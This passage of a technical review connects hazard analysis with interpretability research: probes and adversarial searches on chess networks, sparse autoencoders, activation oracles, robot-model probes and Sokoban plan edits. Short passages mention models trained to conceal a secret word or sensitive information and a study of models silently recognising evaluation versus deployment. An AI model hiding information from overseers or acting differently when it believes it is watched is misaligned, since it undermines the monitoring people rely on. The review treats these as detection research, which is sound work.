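| Training games | Syntax | Path obstruction | Pseudo-legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The networks learned which piece stood on a given square much sooner than they learned to avoid errors that involve several pieces. Writing the type of piece beside some of the moves in training cut syntax errors from 168 to 20 with 15,000 games, but path-obstruction errors rose from 48 to 58. Help with one belief evidently didn't fix the rest, although some answers may have moved from one error category to another when the network got the piece right.

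The categories give an engineer a sensible first guess at the fault without examining the network's internals. But a blocked-path error could come from a false belief about where a piece is, a wrong belief about how pieces move, or a failure to apply a correct belief.

### A search for unsound moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) went looking for illegal moves deliberately. They call a network sound if its chosen move is always legal after any legal sequence:

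$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing$$

Here $W(s)$ is the set of moves the rules allow after the sequence *s*, and $m(s)$ is the move the network chooses. A sound network never makes an illegal move, though it may leave some legal moves unused. A single illegal move disproves soundness, but no number of ordinary test games can prove it.

The researchers trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers, by combining six sets of games with four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games by people or chess programs. The four methods came from two objectives. Some networks learned to predict the next item in the game record, and others to spread their probability over every legal continuation. For each objective, the researchers trained one version normally and another together with a board probe. On ordinary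 unseen games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves at least 99.7 percent of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent play White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings. The opponent always made legal moves, but picked them to lead the network into an error:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} f(s, a)$$

The function *f* scores each available move, and changing *f* gives a different attack. They tried five. The results below are for a network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next item:

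| How the opponent picks its move | Runs with any failure | Runs with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97% | 45% |
| At random | 67% | 9% |
| Maximise the probe's error | 54% | 13% |
| Play the move the network considers least likely | 52% | 26% |
| Play the move the network considers most likely | 17% | 6% |

The middle column isn't the rate of illegal moves, because it also includes runs in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. The published breakdown also leaves some failures unexplained. Under random play, 67 percent of runs failed, but illegal moves and wrong predictions that the game was over together account for only 26 percent of runs.

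None of the 24 networks was sound, and the direct search for illegal replies made most of them fail in nearly every run. One of the hardest to break had learned next-item prediction from 16 million human games without a board probe, and the direct search made it fail in just under 40 percent of runs. This rose to 67 percent when the game began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86 percent with 60. The network apparently failed less often without the random openings because its usual style of play kept it in familiar positions. A controller that performs well on routine flights could be unsound in the same way.

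### Whether a false board explains the failures

Finding an unsafe action doesn't show what caused it. Balogh and Jelasity sorted chess move errors into seven types, and say that only two of them, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model had a false belief about the board. The most common errors were always ambiguous, such as trying to move a piece that is blocked or that can't stop a check.

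They therefore looked for evidence in the probes. If a network chooses moves using the board that a probe decodes, an opponent who makes that board as wrong as possible should cause many illegal moves. This attack increased the probe's errors, but it caused fewer failures than random play on the network above and on most of the others. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the models.

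That comparison is weaker than it looks. When only illegal moves count as successes, maximising the probe's error did better than random play on 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though sometimes only slightly. Some of random play's other successes may also be due to long games. The training games never exceeded 150 moves, and many of the networks became unreliable beyond that length. Against the network in the table, games lasted an average of 107 moves after the opening with random play, compared with 44 when maximising the probe's error.

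This doesn't show that the false boards caused the illegal moves either, because a position that the probe decodes incorrectly may be hard for the network in other ways. Step 2 of the procedure tests this more directly by checking whether each illegal move would have been legal on the decoded board.

According to the caption in Balogh and Jelasity's paper, 14 percent of the illegal moves that the attack on the probe forced in this network were legal on the decoded board. Across all 24 networks, the share ranged from 2 to 58 percent. The main text instead defines these figures as the share of moves that were also illegal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the low figures show the false board did not cause the errors, which makes sense only if the caption is right. If only 14 percent of the moves had been illegal on the decoded board, the other 86 percent would have been legal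 there, which would support the view that the false board did cause the errors.

The caption's reading also fits the most accurate probes. When a probe decodes the board accurately, an illegal move is nearly always illegal on the decoded board too, so the share of illegal moves that are legal there should be close to zero. The reported figure was 5 percent for another network trained on the same 10 million games, whose probe had an accuracy that rounded to 100 percent on ordinary games.

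A false decoded board could therefore explain at most one in seven of the first network's illegal moves, and even that fraction needs the correction in step 3, which Balogh and Jelasity did not attempt. The probe for this network was right on 95.5 percent of squares in ordinary games, so it got about three squares wrong per board. If errors were independent, it would decode the whole board correctly only about 5 percent of the time. With that many errors, some illegal moves will be legal on the decoded board by chance.

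The 58 percent figure comes from a network trained on only 500,000 human games, whose probe was right on 98.5 percent of squares, or about one wrong square per board. False beliefs are a more plausible explanation for this network's mistakes, so an analyst could start here by correcting the network's internal board and checking whether its moves become legal.

### An accurate board that the network may not use

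Balogh and Jelasity trained the nearly perfect probe together with its network, so the network learned to store a readable board as well as to predict moves. The direct search still made this network fail in 98 percent of runs and play an illegal move in 45 percent. Step 4 applies because the decoded state was almost always right and the actions were still wrong. Either the network can't turn a correct board into legal moves, or the training gave it a copy of the board that the probe reads but the move predictions don't depend on.

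Balogh and Jelasity favour the second explanation. For each of their networks, they calculated the direction in which changing the final activations would reduce the probe's error, and the direction that would improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1 (1 is exactly perpendicular). This is consistent with separate copies, but weak evidence on its own, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional activation space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

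They also compared the legal moves on the decoded board with the moves to which the network gave at least 1 percent probability. The two sets often differed, even when the probe decoded the board almost perfectly. Part of this difference is harmless for a network trained on good players' games, which may give a legal move almost no probability because the move is bad.

The main objection to their conclusion is that they probed only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its next move. A board may still be readable there after earlier layers have used it, and changes to this leftover copy might not affect the move. Li and colleagues began their edits to Othello-GPT in its middle layers, and those edits did change the predicted moves. Karvonen found chess boards easiest to decode at a layer well before the last, and Cao and colleagues chose the sixth of Othello-GPT's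 eight layers because probes were accurate there.

The labels may also have made the probe less accurate. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces by colour, which is harder for linear probes than "mine" and "yours". On the network trained on 16 million human games, their separately fitted probe got 97.0 percent of squares right. Karvonen's probes got 99.1 and 99.6 percent on networks trained on the same collection. If errors were independent, the three probes would get the whole board right 14, 56 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. The networks and the chess notation also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the probes.

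Balogh and Jelasity's results are compatible with those of Davis and colleagues, who changed a chess network's moves by deleting pieces from its represented board, because a network could choose moves using a board in its middle layers while a probe on its last layer reads a copy that no longer affects the move. Balogh and Jelasity's study is still a serious warning for accident analysis. An analyst using their nearly perfect probe would have seen a correct board before an illegal move and might have blamed the control algorithm without examining the board that the network used.

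Researchers could run a better test on the same networks. Othello-GPT makes so few natural mistakes that there is little to correct, but the direct search produced about 445 illegal moves from 1,000 openings on one chess network. Researchers could fit probes to every layer, find a layer where editing the represented board changes the network's moves, and then correct that board just before each illegal move. The share of moves that became legal would be a direct estimate of how often a false board caused the error.

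### Right answers that don't reach the output

In many cases, a language model gives a wrong output even though the state decoded from its activations is correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model failed to produce the right answer to a factual question in 1,000 attempts, although a score computed from its activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. An analyst looking only at the model's answers would have concluded that it didn't know the fact.

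In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that could harm patients. They gave 400 patient descriptions to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 called for medical action, but the model flagged only 65 of them (45 percent) in its replies. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which means it almost always scored a hazardous case higher than a harmless one.

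The researchers call this a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two numbers measure different things. They also counted a hazard as flagged only if the reply contained certain keywords. A better method of reading the replies raised the detection rate to 73 percent, so much of the original gap came from the keyword scoring.

The probe's score may be inflated too. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only whether a doctor had written the text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which compares probes with models' stated answers on a different task, includes a useful check for this kind of problem. It tests the probes on questions with misleading wording, alongside classifiers that see only the text.

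Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations. Their best method pushed the activations towards the pattern seen when the model detected a hazard. It fixed 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. Another method amplified 20 features associated with hazards and changed no classifications. If the model already represented the hazards correctly, these edits were meant to make it act on a true belief it already had. They mostly failed, which suggests that the model's replies depend little on the information at those points, or that later layers undo an edit to a single layer.

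In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated the conclusions that followed from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.96. Part of that came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 with the premises removed.

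A language model scores every possible next word before choosing one. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but "yes" always scored higher, even for wrong conclusions. When the researchers subtracted a fixed number from the gap, chosen using other sets of premises, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. In STPA's terms, the fault was a badly set threshold in the control algorithm.

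A threshold can't fix every such failure. When Villuri and colleagues had a larger model answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", in some cases it scored the wrong letter higher almost every time. It had evidently computed the answer but connected it to the wrong output. In another task, the small model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, and neither the output scores nor a probe did much better than chance. This suggests that the model never computed the ant's position and so had no correct belief for an edit to bring out.

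Engineers can make the same comparison on a brake network that computes a score and brakes when the score passes a threshold. If the score is reliably higher for a moving aircraft than for a stopped one but never reaches the threshold, they can lower the threshold without decoding anything. If the score doesn't distinguish the two cases but a probe does, they need to find out where the information is lost. If neither distinguishes them, they should look at the sensors and the training.

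## Beliefs the analyst did not think to look for

An analyst can fit a probe only for a variable that someone has named, but some accidents depend on a variable that nobody thought to name. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state whose cars had an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

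The device's process model did not include the possibility that something else was carrying the car. If the device had been a neural network, an analyst could have fitted perfect probes for "engine running" and "car moving" and still missed the fault.

### The handbook's list as a checklist

Leveson and Thomas give STPA analysts a list of beliefs to consider for each unsafe control action, to help them think of ones they might otherwise miss. The experiments on games and artificial tasks cover some of these beliefs better than others.

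| Belief about | Recovered so far? | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Yes | Probes read over 99% of squares in Othello and chess |
| Previous states | Partly | Probes found discs that had just flipped, and agents remembered a sign at the start of a corridor |
| Modes | Partly | A probe estimated which of two games was in progress |
| Capabilities of the process | No | None |
| Dynamic behaviour | Partly | Researchers traced neurons that follow local, approximate rules |
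| Future states | Partly | Estimates of the chance of winning at poker correlated at 0.59 with simulated values |
| Sensors and actuators | No | None |
| Other controllers | Partly | Probes separated strong from weak chess players 90.5% of the time |

Even the row for modes covers less than it seems to, because the experiment with two games tested only the mode of the process (such as takeoff or cruise). Leveson and Thomas distinguish three others: the mode of the automation (such as fault handling), the supervisory mode (who is in command), and the mode of the display.

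The empty row for sensors and actuators matters most because many accidents involve them. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker set an interlock to hold the bomb-bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open until he released the interlock hours later. The door then closed and killed him. A controller in that position needs to represent a command that it has issued but the actuator has not yet carried out. Engineers could test for this belief by jamming an actuator in a simulator and using the jam as the label for a probe.

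An analyst who fills in every row still can't conclude that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas end their list with "other relevant aspects of the system or environment", and they warn that the more detailed controller model in their appendix is almost surely incomplete and should not serve as a checklist.

### When a probe finds nothing

Even an analyst who does think of ferries might fit a probe for "something is carrying the car" to a neural anti-theft device and find that the probe does no better than one fitted to an untrained network. The device's network may lack the belief, but there are at least two other explanations.

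A probe may miss information because the network stores it in another form, as Othello-GPT did when it recorded discs as "mine" and "yours". The anti-theft network might represent how regularly the car rocks, which would distinguish a ferry from a tow truck only in combination with other activations. The analyst may also have probed the wrong layer. The best layer varies between networks, and Shai and colleagues found a belief state that no single layer held in full.

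To find out why a probe failed, the analyst can first check, without a probe, whether the device's sensors give the same readings on a ferry as on a tow truck. If they do, no network could distinguish the two, and the designers need another sensor. If the readings differ, the analyst can probe each layer separately and then all of them together, try a non-linear probe with suitable controls, and fit the same kind of probe to a variable that the network is known to represent. If that probe fails too, the problem is probably the method.

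A failed probe alone can't show that the network lacks a belief about being on a ferry, so the analyst can also compare activations directly, using simulated journeys that differ only in whether the car is on a ferry. If the activations are nearly the same at every layer, the belief is probably missing. A clear difference means that the activations depend on something about the ferry, though it may be only the engine noise.

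### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no named variable. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations *h* as a longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to minimise

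$$\|h - \hat h\| + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The output is a dictionary of directions, called features, and a number for how active each one is at a given position. The features have no names, so a person has to look at the positions that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

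*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found a feature in a chess network for a knight on F3, which a square-by-square probe would also have detected. It found another that responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, and one for moves that end a diagonal check by creating a pin. An analyst who had listed only the contents of the squares would not have probed for either of these two. Many of the other features reflected surface details, such as the presence of a particular character in the game record.

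Early results on Othello were discouraging. In 2024, a researcher fitted linear probes that could read 180 combinations of a square and its contents, then looked for single autoencoder features that could do the same. Only 9 of the 180 combinations had an accurate feature, and all nine features detected whether a square was empty, which is easier because it depends only on whether anyone has played there. Changes to the training raised the count to 33. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* cites that figure when explaining why it measures success differently.

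They suspected that one feature per square was the wrong thing to expect. A feature might respond to a common group of discs, for example, so that whenever it is active, several squares are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* therefore scores autoencoders in two ways. Coverage takes the best single feature for each piece on each square and averages their F1 scores. Reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that are right at least 95 percent of the time when active, then combines them to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games. These are the best scores from over 500 autoencoders per game:

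| Game and measure | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Most of the information about the board is therefore spread over many features. But the reconstruction method used the true boards to decide what each feature meant, so it doesn't show that someone who didn't know about the board could have worked it out from the features. A hazard analyst looking for an unknown belief is closer to that person's position.

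The same experiments suggest that such an analyst would also have trouble telling a good autoencoder from a poor one. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored no better than those with 4,096 on the usual measures, which don't require labels. The larger ones did better only on the two board measures, which require a list of what to look for.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues for using autoencoders rather than linear probes on Othello-GPT because autoencoders separate combined features more cleanly, while probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. This is compatible with the lower scores above, since a cleanly separated feature may still not match a square. Cao and colleagues, who used autoencoders in their detector for illegal moves, compared eight types of autoencoder at a setting where about 219 of 8,192 features were active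 at once. An analyst would therefore have to interpret about 219 unnamed features to describe a board with 64 squares.

Finding a feature also doesn't show that the network uses it. The chess edits that Davis and colleagues built from features had little effect.

### Asking another model what the activations mean

An activation oracle replaces the unnamed list with an answer in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of a language model and trained it to answer questions about the original model's activations. The question contains placeholder words, and after the copy's second layer the researchers add an activation *v* from the original model to the copy's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

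$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling makes the added activation the same size as the one already there. The copy trained on about a million examples, including questions about the original model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the activations. After this training, a user can ask the copy anything.

In one of the main tests, twenty models had learned to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the activations. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, and the oracle received activations only from a sentence giving the person's name. It answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for openly available models and 35 percent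 for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the openly available models got over 80 percent right.

These results show that an oracle can recover facts absent from the text, but is usually wrong on hard questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

It is hard to tell whether an answer reports the network's belief or the oracle's own guess, since the oracle is itself a capable language model. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed a test in which guessing from nearby words would not help. They gave a model either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary measurement missing, and collected 54 neutral phrases that fitted both, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle read activations from the same words in each case, so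 only the model's internal state could differ.

The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59 percent of the complete problems. The test assumes that the model had noticed the gap, so the oracle may have failed in some cases because the model had not. But an oracle that was reading the model's state should not have raised so many false alarms.

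Two other results from Jakkli and colleagues suggest that the oracle was guessing. When it was asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369. When it was asked what a Chinese model was concealing about politically sensitive events, it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, because it had the same training data as that model and could answer without reading it. But the oracle was not always guessing. It detected that the researchers had shifted a model slightly towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the text.

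*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training questions and gave the oracles activations from five neighbouring layers. The oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, and their answers became less vague. Some oracles answer "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. On one task, accuracy was 50 percent although the scores behind the answers had an AUROC of 0.83, so it is better to read the scores than the answers. On narrow tasks, further training did not make the oracles better than simple linear probes.

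Repeating a question helps filter the answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases passed the filter. An oracle that always gives the answer "12" is also consistent, so agreement is evidence of truth only where someone has checked that consistent answers tend to be correct.

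A hazard analyst might want to ask which mode a model believes it is in. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the last one named. It would be sensible to ask again with no activations and with activations from an unrelated run, because an answer that stays the same didn't come from the model's state.

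The model an oracle is trained on may matter too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained on an ordinary model with oracles trained on models that hide a secret word, and reports blind spots for specific concepts. An oracle trained on a faulty controller might be least able to report the belief that causes the controller's fault.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

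In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a method that needs no second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation would tend to make a language model say, now or later. For layer *l*, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations at one word changes the final layer at that word and the words after it, and average over 1,000 texts:

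$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ and applying the model's output step scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, these words included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither appeared in its output.

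The researchers tested whether the model used a representation, as well as whether it was present. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the representations of many concepts into two parts, one made up of lens directions and the other containing the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. A linear probe could therefore read a concept very accurately from activations that have little effect on what the model reports.

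The lens has no knowledge of its own to guess from, which is an advantage over an oracle. But a word on its list does not by itself establish that the model holds a belief. When the model counted the characters in a 40-character line, the list contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A concept also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was not mentioned. If "stopped" appeared on the list for a driving agent, an analyst could not tell whether the agent represented its own car as stopped, the car ahead as stopped, or a stop that it was considering. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without the relations between them, misses concepts with no single-word name, and produces some lists that make no sense.

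It can also miss information that the model is using. In one test, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared on the list only when the researchers asked when the events took place. They conclude that well-practised, automatic processing bypasses these representations. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. Routine braking might bypass them too, so a list that shows no dangerous belief would be poor evidence that a controller holds none.

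Neither word-based method transfers directly to a network that outputs a brake pressure, because the network can't be retrained to answer questions and has no vocabulary. The same averaging would show how an activation tends to affect later pressure, but it wouldn't produce a word to explain why. Autoencoders work on any network, but the analyst has to name the features they find.

### Combining the list with a search

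Leveson and Thomas say that examining every potential flaw to see whether it could cause an unsafe action is "hopeless for complex systems", and that analysts should always start from the hazards. Going through 8,192 features one by one would be that kind of search. But an analyst could use the hazards to decide where to search. The following procedure is a proposal, which none of the studies above has tried:

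1. For each unsafe control action, use the handbook's list to name the beliefs that could cause it, and test them with probes and interventions.
2. Collect the unsafe actions that none of those beliefs explains, and pair each with a safe action in a similar situation.
3. Find the autoencoder features whose activity differs between the two groups, and inspect only those. If the controller is a language model, an oracle or the Jacobian lens can suggest names.
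4. Turn each suggestion into a variable that a simulator can label, then fit a probe on new data and test the variable by intervention.
5. Add any variable that passes to the list, and ask which other unsafe actions it could cause.

Step 4 is essential because a search this wide will produce false positives. Even if none of the 8,192 features were related to the unsafe actions, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would flag about 410 of them.

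For the anti-theft device, step 3 might reveal a feature that is active when a car rocks slowly with its engine off. An analyst who saw that most of the recordings came from the harbour would think of ferries. The engineers could then train the network to treat that kind of movement differently.

If the network doesn't represent the rocking, there is no such feature to find. The analyst could instead search for pairs of situations in which the activations are nearly the same but the correct commands differ. The analyst can automate this search without specifying in advance what distinguishes the situations, then examine the pairs to work it out. But the search can only find situations that are in the data. A simulator written by people who never thought of ferries won't include one, so the analyst would need recordings from cars in use.

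## Robots, vehicles and language-model agents

No program can compute the true state of a kitchen, a road or a company's computer network as one can for an Othello board, so anyone who fits a probe there has to get the true state from another source and decide which few facts to label. Researchers have taken labels from simulators, from whether a task succeeded, from what the network did next, and from text that states the facts. The choice limits which false beliefs a probe can expose. Recordings from cars in use would include situations that a simulator's designers forgot, such as ferry crossings, but they come without labels.

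### Objects in a robot's activations

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. OpenVLA, an openly available example, has about 7 billion weights and learned from nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. At each step it outputs seven numbers that specify how the robot's hand moves and turns and whether its gripper opens or closes.

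In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA for facts about objects. In their ten simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. They wrote detector functions that read the simulator and marked, at every moment, which of 224 statements about objects were true, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate". Another 12 statements were about the robot's own action, such as "the gripper holds bowl 1" or "the arm should move towards the plate". They fitted linear probes to each of the network's 33 sets of activations and tested them on episodes not used for fitting.

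Accuracy was above 90 percent in most layers, but a probe could score that high on some statements by always giving the same answer. The researchers dropped only statements that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of frames, so for a statement true in 5 percent of frames, always answering "no" would be right 95 percent of the time. The objects other than the two bowls also started in the same places in every task, and the robot always aimed for the plate, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge made probing much easier. They had expected the network to represent objects in earlier layers and actions in later ones, and suggest that the lack of variety may have hidden such a pattern.

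The OpenVLA experiment did not include edits to the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probes decode. The data came only from successful episodes, five for each task. In a successful episode, a gripper that has closed around a bowl nearly always holds it, so a probe for "the gripper holds bowl 1" could have learned to detect a closed gripper. Such a probe would wrongly report a held bowl when the gripper had closed on nothing, which is the situation an accident investigator cares about.

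As the robot moved, the researchers sent the decoded statements to DIARC, a program that reasons about a robot's situation using explicit statements. This may be the most useful part of the work for hazard analysis. If the probes output that a bowl is both on the plate and inside the drawer, DIARC can detect the contradiction. Either a probe has decoded the activations incorrectly or the network's representations conflict, and an engineer can discover this without knowing where the bowl is. Few other checks would work on a robot outside a simulator, where nobody has detectors for the true state.

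### Predicting what the camera will show

Othello-GPT had to infer the board from a list of moves, but a robot's camera shows where objects are. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) consider it trivial that the network represents some information about the present scene, and look instead for information about how the scene will change.

OpenVLA first turns each image into a list of numbers *e*, called an embedding. The researchers fitted a probe *f* to predict, from the activations $a_t$ at one moment, how the embedding would change over the next *K* steps:

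$$f(a_t) \approx e_{t+K} - e_t$$

The labels here come from the recording, which includes the later image. With 400 episodes of simulated tasks, the best probes reached an R² of between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 thirty steps ahead. The longer predictions did better because a single step changes the image so little that noise dominates. Probes given only the current embedding did worse in every comparison, so the network's later processing adds something that helps predict the change.

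A probe could score well even if the network has no model of the objects. Over thirty steps, much of what changes in the image is the arm, which the network controls, so the probe could succeed by reading which way the arm is about to move. To test whether the network also represents what will happen to a bowl in the arm's path, researchers could compare scenes in which the arm makes the same movement but the objects respond differently, for example because one bowl is stuck to the table.

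The predicted change is also a list of unnamed numbers, so an analyst can't tell from it that the network predicts the bowl will end up on the plate. Molinari and colleagues propose translating the list with a sparse autoencoder so that a person could approve or veto a movement based on its predicted result, but they did not train one. They averaged the activations over all parts of the image to save computing time, which they say ruled out interventions.

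### Detectors for a robot that is failing

A robot's operator may only need a warning that something is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a robot model's last layer and outputs a single score for how likely the task is to fail. In its simpler version, a small network *g* rates the activations $e_\tau$ at each moment, σ squeezes each rating to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

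$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Labelling takes little work, since someone only has to record whether each run succeeded. Training then pushes the score up throughout the failed runs and down throughout the successful ones. The researchers tested this version and one with a memory on three robot models, including OpenVLA, in four simulated set-ups. On new runs of tasks used in training, the average AUROC was about 0.82. On tasks the detector had never seen, it was 0.77 for the version with a memory and 0.78 for the simpler one, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The simpler version also did best on a real robot arm, tested on 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

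A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold. An engineer picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the method uses the scores of successful runs to set a threshold for each moment. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the experiments, those runs came from familiar tasks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover unfamiliar ones. The paper reports that these robots have success rates of 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

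The paper reports that the detector can raise the alarm early in a run, potentially before the failure happens. An early alarm helps an operator, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, including those before anything went wrong, so a high early score could mean that the network has misjudged something or that the task is hard. Success is also a coarse label for safety. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many mistakes in simulated household tasks that the usual measures of success don't count. A detector trained on those measures would learn to treat a successful run with such mistakes as good.

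In two of the failures that *SAFE* illustrates, a robot missed the object it was reaching for and made the placing movement anyway. This looks like a false belief, because the movement would have been right if the gripper had been holding something. Researchers could test this by refitting Lu and colleagues' probe for a held object on data that include failed grasps, and by editing the representation from "holding" to "not holding". The failure score doesn't distinguish a false belief from a bad choice of movement, but researchers can use it to choose which moments to probe.

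### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that researchers can recover an agent's predictions, and that the agent acts on them, comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of how boxes move. Each of its network's three layers keeps 32 activations for each grid square and updates them three times before every move.

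They fitted linear probes for two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each probe reads only the 32 activations for its own square and chooses among five answers (up, down, left, right and never), so it has 160 weights. The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the plan was already in the activations and was not computed by the probes.

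The answers for all the squares together form a map of the agent's intended routes, which are usually connected and lead from boxes to targets. In one level, Bush and colleagues saw the agent plan a direct route for a box, drop it because it was not feasible, and plan a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans came closer to what it later did.

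They then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to the activations for the first square of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each kind, and ran the same test with random vectors of similar size.

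| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one random direction to the next, so the 56 percent for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than it appears on its own. The other results leave little doubt that the agent uses these representations. Bush and colleagues also tried edits that pushed the agent towards the best plan in levels it could not solve unaided, and report that these influenced it as expected. This is close to the test an accident analyst needs, which checks whether correcting a representation also corrects the action.

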